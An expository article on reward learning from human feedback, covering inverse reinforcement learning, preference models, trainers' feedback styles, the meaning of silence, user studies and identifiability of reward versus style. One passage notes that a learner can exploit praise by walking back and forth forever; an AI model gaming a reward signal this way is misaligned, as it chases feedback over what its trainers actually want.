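# Reward learning from users who give feedback in different styles

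## Rewards, feedback and feedback styles

Reward learning uses what people do or say to estimate what they want. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and a machine can then choose behaviour that scores well under that rule. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two answers, a score out of 100, a thumbs-up, or no response at all. People use these signals differently. One trainer praises good behaviour and lets mistakes pass, while another corrects mistakes and lets good behaviour pass. Two raters who think an answer is equally good may score it 6 and 8. Most methods assume that everyone uses the signals in the same way, so they can draw the wrong conclusion from sincere feedback.

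Some reward functions are easy to write by hand. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to collect more reward, the controller learns to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good meeting summary or considerate driving, so developers of language models use a learned reward instead. People judge sample answers, a model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

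*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. An agent acts, a person watches and responds, software uses the response to update the estimated reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to the new estimate. This update requires a feedback model, which assumes a probability for each signal the person might give, depending on the reward, the situation and the person's habits.

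### Learning from behaviour and from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, usually demonstrations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998: given a record of how an agent behaves, what it senses and a model of its surroundings, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a problem of probability, and their model of the demonstrator is still the standard one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

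P(action a in situation s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the demonstrator. Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how closely choices follow the reward. Suppose there are two actions and one has a Q-value higher by 1. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks between them at random; at β = 1 the better action has a probability of 73%, and at β = 3 it has 95%. Someone who behaves like this makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often than cheap ones.

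The system uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the observed actions. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies that by the probability of the observed actions under the candidate, and rescales the results to sum to one. Often several candidates remain plausible. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of a demonstrator who keeps returning to one state, where the preferred action leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. A high reward at any of the three states would explain the behaviour. IRL has still worked at scale, mostly in versions that return a single best guess. Bajgar and colleagues list navigation in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic among its uses.

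Preference learning starts from comparisons or ratings of outputs. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. A person prefers output a to output b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(β (r(a) − r(b))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two outputs. A difference of 1 in reward gives 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, just as for the two actions above. The agreement is no accident. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons alike as noisily rational choices, and only the list of options changes: two outputs in a comparison, every path the person could have shown in a demonstration. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding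 10 to the reward of every output would leave each probability where it was.

### Taste, style and reliability

Both formulas describe one person, or many people who are all alike. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive the same 100 answers from a chatbot and can only respond with a thumbs-up. Ana presses the button 80 times and Ben presses it 50 times. If Ben likes only 50 of the answers, the two differ in taste, and the chatbot should write differently for Ben. If Ben likes the same 80 answers as Ana but presses the button for only 50 of them, they differ in feedback style, and the chatbot should change nothing. A feedback style is the rule by which a person turns a judgement into a signal. If Ben presses at random without reading, they differ in reliability, and the chatbot should ignore Ben's clicks.

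The count of 50 fits all three explanations. A longer record would reveal random clicking, since random clicks fall equally on good and bad answers. Taste and style are harder to distinguish, because a person who clicks only for outstanding answers leaves much the same record as a person who likes only outstanding answers.

Differences in taste matter even when everyone's feedback perfectly reflects their preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) illustrates this with an example in which users are split almost evenly between two answers. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time, and one that chooses between the answers in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Correcting for feedback style doesn't solve this problem, because the users want different answers.

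Differences in feedback style are easiest to see in rating scales. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models a rater's score as a slope times the reward, plus an offset and some noise. Ignoring noise, a rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 50 gives 50 to an answer with reward 0 and 70 to an answer with reward 1. A rater with a slope of 80 and an offset of 10 gives them 10 and 90. The two raters agree about which answer is better and differ only in how they use the scale. Real ratings are messier. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people used different numbers of rating classes and frequently gave different ratings to performances with comparable task scores. The number of classes looks like a matter of style, but the different ratings for comparable performances could be due to carelessness, or participants may have cared about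 something that the task's official score leaves out.

Models of annotator reliability commonly give each annotator a separate β. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a coefficient to represent an annotator's commitment, from 1 for someone who follows the ideal Bradley–Terry model down to 0 for someone who labels at random. Differences in reliability can also be mistaken for differences in taste. An annotator who picks a over b 60% of the time may see a reward difference of 0.4 and choose with β = 1, or see a difference of 4 and choose with β = 0.1. One coefficient per annotator may also be too crude because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

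### Interpreting silence

Users of deployed systems most often give no feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant at Google, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. Many feedback models don't include giving no feedback as an option. In Jeon and colleagues' treatment of reward and punishment, for instance, the person can choose only +1 or −1.

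Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model that treats silence as feedback, along with reward and punishment. Their motivating example is dog training. Many trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done the wrong thing. If a trainer only ever punished, silence would mean that the dog had done well.

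In the model, the trainer has a target behaviour in mind and judges whether the learner's latest action matches it, with a probability ε of judging wrongly. After an action that seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise gives a reward. After an action that seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise gives a punishment. The target behaviour is the trainer's taste, μ₊ and μ₋ make up the style, and ε is a measure of reliability. Silence can come about after a correct judgement or a mistaken one, so its probability has two terms:

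P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

A trainer with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 nearly always rewards and seldom punishes. Silence follows a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, so it is about 6 to 1 evidence that the action was wrong. If μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, the trainer nearly always punishes and seldom rewards, and silence is about 6 to 1 evidence that the action was right.

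| Signal | Rewarding trainer, right action | Rewarding trainer, wrong action | Punishing trainer, right action | Punishing trainer, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Punishment | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Explicit signals carry the same weight under both styles. With either trainer, a reward is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, because the chance of giving explicit feedback cancels out of the ratio and leaves (1 − ε)/ε. In this model, style therefore changes only the meaning of silence, but that effect is large. With the rewarding trainer, two silences after the same action count about 38 to 1 against it, which is stronger evidence than one explicit punishment.

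The task that Loftin and colleagues gave their volunteers illustrates the effect on a learner. A virtual dog stands in the middle of a screen, a rat approaches from one of the four edges, and the trainer teaches the dog where to run. Before any feedback, each direction has a 25% chance of being correct. The dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. If the learner assumes the rewarding style, the probability that left was correct falls to about 5%. If it assumes the punishing style, the probability rises to about 67%. If it assumes μ₊ = μ₋, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so the probability stays at 25%.

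A wrong assumption about the trainer's style does lasting damage. Suppose the trainer follows the rewarding style and the learner assumes the punishing one. Silence then follows 86% of the dog's mistakes, and each time the learner multiplies the odds in favour of the mistake by six. Assuming μ₊ = μ₋ avoids this, but the learner then learns nothing from silent episodes. How much it loses depends on the user. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up after 1% of the answers that seem good, and never a thumbs-down, so that μ₊ = 0.99 and μ₋ = 1. With ε still at 0.05, each silence shifts the odds by less than 1%, and a learner that ignores it loses very little.

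The model simplifies feedback by allowing only one strength of praise and one of blame. It also holds μ₊ and μ₋ constant throughout a session, although Loftin and colleagues note that trainers may change strategy as the agent's behaviour changes. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticise the whole field for such simplifications. They argue that models of feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic, since an expert and a novice can judge different things, a doctor may evaluate a system's output more carefully than a smartphone user would, and people's energy and motivation change over time. Metz and colleagues add that feedback depends on the interface, which determines what the person can see and how they can respond. A feedback style estimated in one session may therefore not hold at a later time or with a different interface.

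### Three ways to choose an interpretation

Any system that learns from feedback makes some assumption about μ₊ and μ₋, even if its designers never consider them. The simplest approach is to interpret each signal the same way for all users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does this with heart emojis, which it treats as a sign of satisfaction whoever sends them, partly because their sentiment seems unambiguous. This is an example of a hand-designed reward, a fixed formula that developers write to turn observed signals into reward. It needs no history from the individual user, and it works as long as users mean the same thing by the same signal.

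Errors in interpreting feedback can compound when a model is trained on the results. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained language models each night on the day's shopping attempts that a separate model had judged successful from the user's reaction. One version of this separate model mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed. The users were simulated and the language models were very small, so this rate is little evidence of how often commercial products would fail, but the mechanism requires only that some users are polite when an attempt fails.

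Designers can instead write a separate interpretation of feedback for each group of users. They might count silence from experienced dog trainers as mild disapproval and ignore it from everyone else. The designers have to guess each group's feedback style correctly, and this approach helps only to the extent that members of a group share a style.

The remaining option is to infer how to interpret each user's feedback from that user's own record, as one of Loftin and colleagues' two algorithms does. This can work for users who don't fit any group, but it requires data from every user and a way to tell an unusual feedback style from unusual preferences.

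Mathematical results concern when a user's record can determine both the reward and the style, and how long that record has to be. The empirical evidence comes from experiments with human and simulated users, individual annotators' records, clicks and reactions in working products, and comparisons between learned and hand-designed rewards.

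## How people differ when they teach the same task

Researchers who study feedback style need to separate it from differences in what people want, so they usually give everyone the same goal and the same kind of learner to teach. If the feedback still differs, people are probably expressing the same goal in different ways.

### Partial credit in a card game

In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot playing the card game Set. Every card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), and the player looks for three cards that are either all the same or all different on each feature. Each board had 12 cards and only one solution. Participants tried the board themselves, saw the solution, and then watched the robot choose three cards at a time until it found the answer. They scored every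 attempt from 1 to 10, and nobody told them how to score a failure.

A correct answer nearly always got a 10. Wrong answers got 4.2 on average, with a wide spread, because people gave partial credit for different things. A wrong answer may contain one or two of the right cards, or it may satisfy the rules on some of the features, and one count can rise while the other falls. On one board, a teacher counting right cards would have seen the robot get worse, from two to one to none, while a teacher counting features that satisfied the rules would have seen it improve from one to three.

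The researchers modelled each person's scores as a weighted sum of the two counts, and this model explained 84% of the variation on average. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. In interviews, participants described their scoring in ways that matched these results. The groups are less distinct than they appear, since each person gave only 34 scores and a small weight could easily have missed statistical significance.

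These people all wanted the same answer, but they can disagree about which of two wrong answers is better. The solution is the only answer that contains all three right cards and satisfies the rules on all four features, so anyone who gives more credit for more cards or more features will rank it first. But someone who counts only cards prefers an answer with two right cards and no satisfied features to one with no right cards and three satisfied features, and someone who counts only features prefers the opposite. Stretching or shifting one person's scores can't turn them into the other's.

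Georgiou and colleagues then tested whether this affects a learner. They used each person's fitted formula to score random attempts on 10 million boards, each cut down to eight cards, and trained a neural network to predict the scores. Each network played by choosing the three cards with the highest predicted score. On 1,000 new boards, the 36 networks found the solution 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. There are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight, so guessing would succeed about 1.8% of the time, and at least one person's consistent and sensible scoring therefore produced a learner hardly better than chance.

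However, the feedback in this simulation came from formulas, not people. The formulas were consistent, whereas human teachers can tire or contradict themselves, and might score differently after seeing a network fail. A different learning algorithm might also favour different formulas. The simulation shows that the choice of scoring rule can determine whether one kind of learner succeeds, but it gives little evidence about how often real lessons would fail.

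Participants who knew more about machine learning, artificial intelligence or Set did not produce significantly better networks. The more experienced groups had only 12 or 13 people each, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), a study of similar size, describes 34 people who corrected a driving agent. Some steered too much and others too little, and some corrected late while others corrected in anticipation. Software could learn these habits from a set of calibration tasks. Experience with real or virtual cars did not significantly predict them, and neither did neuroticism, the personality trait that came closest.

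### Praise, punishment and silence

Loftin and colleagues distinguish four training styles by when a trainer responds explicitly. A balanced trainer responds to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. A reward-focused trainer passes that threshold only for right actions, a punishment-focused trainer only for wrong ones, and an inactive trainer for neither. The researchers counted how many trainers used each style in two studies with volunteers and several with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Everyone taught a version of the dog-and-rat task described earlier.

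| Style | Volunteers, 227 sessions | Mechanical Turk, 519 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The Mechanical Turk column combines the three studies that varied the learner's appearance. In both columns, trainers who mostly punish are rare. So a designer who had to guess what silence means would do better to treat it as mild disapproval, or to ignore it, than to treat it as approval.

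The most common style differs between the two columns, and there are several possible reasons. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online communities of dog trainers, where the reward-focused style is common. The paid workers received a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. The researchers also left out Mechanical Turk sessions in which the learner never reached 50% accuracy, so that column omits some people whose feedback worked badly.

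In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The pattern was weaker in the second study, but only four of its participants had no experience, which left little to compare. In the first study, 44% of sessions began in a reward-focused style, compared with 75% in the second, and the mix of participants seems to have contributed a good deal to this difference.

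The learner's appearance made less difference than Loftin and colleagues expected. They thought people would be reluctant to punish a learner that looked like a dog, so they also presented it as a robot, a snake and a plain arrow. Reward-focused sessions made up 14% of the total for the dog and between 9% and 12% for the others, and the differences were not statistically significant. When the dog cried out after being punished, the share rose to 24%, compared with 14% or 10% for a silent dog, depending on the size of the bonus. The researchers conclude that such conditions influenced trainers. Their tests don't establish this, but the samples with the crying dog were small (25 and 46 sessions), and an effect of that size would be plausible.

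The 50% thresholds make the styles look more distinct than they are. Suppose two trainers both stay silent after 12% of right actions, but one stays silent after 49% of wrong actions and the other after 51%. The first counts as balanced and the second as reward-focused, yet silence from either is about 4 to 1 evidence of a mistake. A third trainer who stays silent after 12% of right actions and 12% of wrong ones also counts as balanced, but that trainer's silence isn't evidence either way. A learner would do better to estimate the two rates directly, because it would then treat the first two trainers alike and the third differently.

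Most trainers kept to one style within a session. When Loftin and colleagues split each session at its midpoint, the style was the same in both halves in 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study and 92% in the second. In the first study, the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. The researchers suggest that once the dog was getting most things right, trainers began to single out its remaining mistakes. The sessions were short and the task was simple, so these results are weak evidence that a style would last for months in a product.

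Many volunteers also gave up. In the first study, 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. The analysis covers only sessions that the trainer ended by declaring the training complete. If some styles made the dog learn slowly, people who used them may have been more likely to leave, which could partly explain why punishment-focused and inactive trainers were rare.

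### Guidance and encouragement

A learner also has to work out which action a signal is about. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send a positive or negative message of any strength at any time, and could click on an object to attach the message to it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the software attributed every message to Sophie's most recent action.

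Many participants used the messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 praised an empty bowl or baking tray while it sat on the shelf in front of the robot. The researchers chose this case because leaving the object there does not merit praise, so the message makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. For eight participants, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had used last.

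A trainer sends such a message for a reason, and a learner that knew the reason could use it. In the model of reward, punishment and silence from the previous section, though, the message could look like a mistake, because it praises an action that deserved no praise. In a follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could take guidance about its next action, and in a second user study its learning improved significantly on several measures.

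Sophie's teachers also favoured praise, with positive messages making up 69.8% of their feedback on average. Most gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better that way. Others may have stopped criticising because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to criticism. A formula that counts praise as +1 and criticism as −1 would overestimate how well this robot was doing unless it adjusted for each teacher's tendency to praise.

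Participants changed how they taught as they got to know the learner. Many tried attaching messages to objects, then stopped when they noticed that this had no special effect. Participants also sent more messages per action as training went on, and some explained that they had realised their feedback was helping. The same people might have stopped giving feedback to a less responsive robot.

### Feedback that depends on progress

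*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) showed that a person's response to an action can depend on how the learner behaved earlier. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog followed a script. In two practice runs, it either walked straight through the green squares, took an unnecessarily long route around them, or took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the long route, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

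| Earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the long route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

Differences in taste probably don't explain the different feedback, because the goal and the step were identical and the researchers had chosen which history each person saw. People were praising improvement and criticising the lack of it. A learner that treated their feedback as a measure of the step's quality would infer that participants disagreed about what the dog should do.

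MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) has the same meaning as before, except that after action a the learner continues with its current behaviour instead of the best one. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the long route 6 and the best route 10. Starting on the long route has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that has been crossing the green squares, and of 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that already knows the best route. The model therefore predicts the change from praise to criticism. For a dog that has always taken the long route, the model predicts a response of zero, but people gave −18.3, so they seem to have expected the dog to improve.

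The advantage function also implies that praise should fade. As the dog comes to choose the right action every time, V(s) rises to meet Q(s, a) and the advantage shrinks to zero. If a trainer praises every success at first and then stops because the dog has mastered the task, a system that assumes a fixed reward-focused style would treat the silence as disapproval. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids this error by adjusting the learner's behaviour in proportion to the feedback on each action and making no change when there is none. They used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot.

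Treating praise as a reward to collect can also go wrong when a trainer praises each step towards a goal but doesn't punish steps back, because the learner can keep collecting praise by walking back and forth for ever. People don't seem to intend their feedback as a reward to maximise. In two virtual animal-training experiments, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) found that a model in which people comment on actions fitted the feedback better than one in which they expect the learner to maximise reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) draw the same conclusion in a later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

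Comments can take many forms if the interface allows them. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people the same videos of two robots learning, one to clean a room and the other to push a medicine box across a table. They asked participants to write how they would help and collected 204 answers. Some people wanted to coach the robot with advice and feedback. Others wanted to re-engineer it, for instance by adding a sensor, or to make the task easier by removing some of the vases it kept hitting. An interface with only reward and punishment buttons would not let such people help in the ways they want.

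Several participants said they would deliberately do nothing, for different reasons. One did not want to move anything once the robot had started to learn the best path. Hilpert and colleagues also describe people who hold back because they think the robot should know the answer by now, or because they have run out of ideas. The two-rate model of silence treats all of these as the same signal. Participants only wrote about what they would do, so the study can't show how often each kind of silence would occur in a real lesson. Another limitation is that one researcher did the main sorting of answers into categories, though colleagues reviewed the result.

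### Clicks without a shared goal

Website users don't share a goal set by an experimenter, so it is much harder to tell whether differences in their behaviour are a matter of style. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) collect several findings from earlier research on recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or products that users see. Beel and colleagues found in 2013 that older users clicked on recommendations at more than three times the rate of younger ones. Khan found in 2017 that men were more likely than women to click "dislike" on YouTube videos.

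As with Ana's and Ben's thumbs-ups, we can't tell from these counts whether the users differ in style or in taste. Older users may click more readily on things that interest them only a little, or the recommendations may have suited them better.

Researchers can learn more about what a signal means if they also ask users for a separate judgement. Maghakian and colleagues cite a 2018 study of online news by Lu and colleagues, in which users clicked 15% of the time on articles that they strongly disliked. A click therefore does not always mean approval, and may instead reflect curiosity or a wish to see how bad an article is. In the laboratory studies, experimenters can check each signal against what they know the learner is supposed to do, whereas a commercial service usually has only the signals.

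### Changing the user instead of the model

If people use feedback in different ways, designers can try to change how they train, instead of changing the learning algorithm, by showing them different information. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, did this with a program that learned Tetris by predicting the trainer's score for each move and choosing the move with the highest predicted score. One group of trainers used the ordinary interface. Another saw a graph of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and a third saw a graph of how uncertain the program was about its moves.

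Both graphs made people train for longer and give more feedback. Trainers who saw the performance graph gave 165% more feedback than the ordinary group, and those who saw the uncertainty graph gave 390% more. But the programs trained with the uncertainty graph performed worst, clearing an average of 645 lines per game after training, compared with 927 in the ordinary group and 1,242 with the performance graph.

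Li and colleagues explain this with the maxim "you get what you measure". The program's measured uncertainty was high in situations unlike any that had already received feedback, so a trainer could shrink the bar by giving any feedback, good or bad. That would account for the large amount of unhelpful feedback. The explanation is plausible, but the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant. After the researchers removed people who never started or who returned under the wrong identity, 51 of the 70 recruits remained, with fewer than 20 in each group.

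A more direct approach is to teach people to give feedback in the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with comparisons between short stretches of driving on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. People can compare two stretches in at least two sensible ways. They can add up the points in each stretch, which the researchers call partial return, or they can ask how far each stretch falls short of the best possible driving, which they call regret:

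partial return: P(1 over 2) = σ(return₁ − return₂)

regret: P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination, so its best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. Stretch 1 is three moves towards the destination, with a return of −3 and a regret of 0. Stretch 2 is three moves in the opposite direction that pick up two coins, for a return of −1. The vehicle is then nine moves away and can still gain 41, for a total of 40. That is 4 below the best possible score, so the regret is 4. A person who judges by partial return prefers stretch 1 with a probability of 12%, while one who judges by regret prefers it with a probability of 98%. A learner that assumes the wrong rule would infer that the person cares more about coins than about arriving, or the reverse.

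The researchers taught every participant the points system before asking for comparisons, so everyone had the same reward function and differences between the groups should come from how they used it. When the screen displayed each stretch's partial return or regret, people's choices moved significantly towards the corresponding rule, with about 40 people in each group. No real product could do this, because its developers would already need to know the reward function. Training people to calculate one of the quantities themselves also worked for both rules, with ten people per group.

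The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. People who had learned the partial-return rule continued to follow it, but people who had learned the regret rule followed it no more closely than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants, and participants' reports of their concentration support this. Untrained people also already followed the regret rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

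Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, while asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly increased agreement with regret instead. With nine or ten people per group, these experiments provide little evidence about which wording is best, but they show that a question can have effects its author didn't intend. Outside the laboratory, when nobody knows a person's reward function, a researcher can't easily check whether a new question has changed how that person reports their preferences or has led them to judge something else.

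Getting people to follow the assumed rule doesn't guarantee a better result. In the original driving game, training people to use partial return made their choices fit that rule much better, yet the reward functions learned from their choices produced worse driving than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability, meaning that even comparisons that closely follow the partial-return rule may not contain enough information to determine the reward.

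## Whether style and reward can be told apart

A learner can use a user's signals to estimate how likely each signal is after each kind of answer or action. With unlimited data these estimates become exact, and the signals provide no further information. If each signal is equally likely under two combinations of reward function and feedback style, both combinations fit any record of signals equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number after every signal, so the ratio between them never changes.

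The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes the same kind of tie between theories of physics. That tie is harmless, because theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. But a machine acts on the reward function it picks, so a tie between reward functions can do a lot of harm. For example, the machine might repeat answers that the user wanted it to avoid.

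### Reversal, scale and offset

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up with probability g(r) to an answer with reward r. A second user has the opposite tastes, so their reward for the same answer is −r. They also use the button the opposite way, giving a thumbs-up with probability h(x) = g(−x) to an answer with reward x. The second user therefore gives a thumbs-up with probability h(−r) = g(r), the same as the first, so no record of button presses can distinguish the two. The same holds for comparisons, where changing the sign of both β and r leaves their product unchanged. People do sometimes reverse a scale by accident, for instance when they take a score of 1 to mean first place.

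The model of reward, punishment and silence has this symmetry too. If we swap right and wrong actions and replace the error rate ε with 1 − ε, every signal keeps its probability. Assuming that trainers judge correctly more than half the time removes the ambiguity. So does knowing that only one of the four directions is correct in the dog-and-rat task, because the reversed interpretation would need three. Assuming that good outcomes are rare can similarly resolve the ambiguity for clicks.

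The scale symmetry arises because choices depend only on β times the difference in reward. A difference of 2 at β = 0.5 and a difference of 1 at β = 1 both give a 73% chance of choosing the option with the higher reward. In general, multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c changes nothing a learner could observe.

When several users share a reward function, their choices can partly separate style from reward. If Ana prefers answer a to answer b 73% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time, the log-odds of their choices are about 1 and 3. Since the reward difference is the same for both, Ben's β must be about three times Ana's. Setting Ana's β to 1 then determines everyone else's β and the rewards. If Ana and Ben have separate reward functions, Ben could be choosing more consistently or could care more about the difference, so each user's rewards need a separate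 unit.

The unit of each user's reward doesn't matter for a system that serves one user at a time, because doubling all of Ben's rewards leaves his best answer the same. It matters when one answer has to serve both Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana prefers a with probability 73% and Ben prefers b with probability 95%. If both have β = 1, b is better for Ben by 3 and worse for Ana by 1, so b has the higher total. If Ben's β is 6 and Ana's is still 1, b is better for Ben by only 0.5, so a has the higher total. More comparisons from Ana and Ben can't determine which β Ben has.

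Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a separate reward function for each user, but assume that the same formula turns reward differences into choices for everyone. If users differ in β, the estimates would make a consistent user look like one with strong preferences. Any rule that adds up users' rewards would then give consistent users more influence.

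*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead assumes one reward function for everyone and lets β vary with facts about the annotator, such as age. To fix the unit, it makes β the sum of a part known in advance and an adjustable part. For example, β might be 1 + k × (age − 40), where the learner estimates k. Doubling the rewards would then require halving everyone's β, which is impossible because the formula fixes β at 1 for 40-year-olds.

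Liu and colleagues require that the known part is not zero for everyone. This isn't quite enough, because the adjustable part must also not be able to reproduce the known part. If the formula were 1 + m + k × (age − 40), with both m and k adjustable, the learner could halve everyone's β by changing them, and the ambiguity would return.

The offset symmetry affects scores. In the straight-line model from earlier, score = a + b r, the rater with a = 50 and b = 20 gives 70 to an answer with reward 1, and a stricter rater with a = 30 and b = 20 gives 70 to an answer with reward 2. A generous rater who is fairly satisfied therefore looks just like a strict one who is delighted. All three symmetries fit into one formula, in which c is any number except zero and d is any number:

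r′ = c r + d, b′ = b / c, a′ = a − b d / c

Substituting these values gives a′ + b′ r′ = a + b r, so every score stays the same. A negative c reverses the scale.

A thumbs-up button has an offset as well. Suppose a user presses it with probability σ(β(r − t)), where r is the reward and t is the user's threshold for responding. Adding the same amount to every reward and to t leaves these probabilities unchanged, so clicks alone can't separate the overall level of reward from the threshold. Ben's 50 clicks were ambiguous for the same reason.

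When a user compares two answers to the same question, the offset cancels, and so does any bonus that depends only on the question. If Ana values help with cooking far more than help with tax, comparisons between two recipes or between two tax answers will never show it. The system can still use these comparisons to choose the better recipe, but not to decide which of the two topics deserves a notification.

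### What stays ambiguous when the style is known

Inverse reinforcement learning has a further ambiguity that remains even if the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Let γ be the discount rate, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, and let Φ be a function that assigns any number to each state (and zero to states where the task ends). Potential shaping replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

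R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, because the next step's reward is discounted by another factor of γ. Only the first state's −Φ(s) remains, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions available in a state shift by the same amount, so a noisily rational person chooses each action with the same probability as before.

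For example, a person walks from the garden to the front door and into the house, where the task ends. The only reward is 10 for entering the house, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the original reward and two shaped versions, with Φ(garden) = 0 throughout.

| Move | Original reward | Φ(door) = 10 | Φ(door) = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden to door | 0 | 9 | 900 |
| Door to house | 10 | 0 | −990 |
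| Door back to garden | 0 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Wait at door | 0 | −1 | −100 |
| Wait in garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original version, the person wants to be indoors. In the next, the person is glad to reach the door and dislikes turning back. Whichever column is true, a person at the door gains 1.9 more by going in than by returning to the garden, so we can't tell which column is true by watching what they do.

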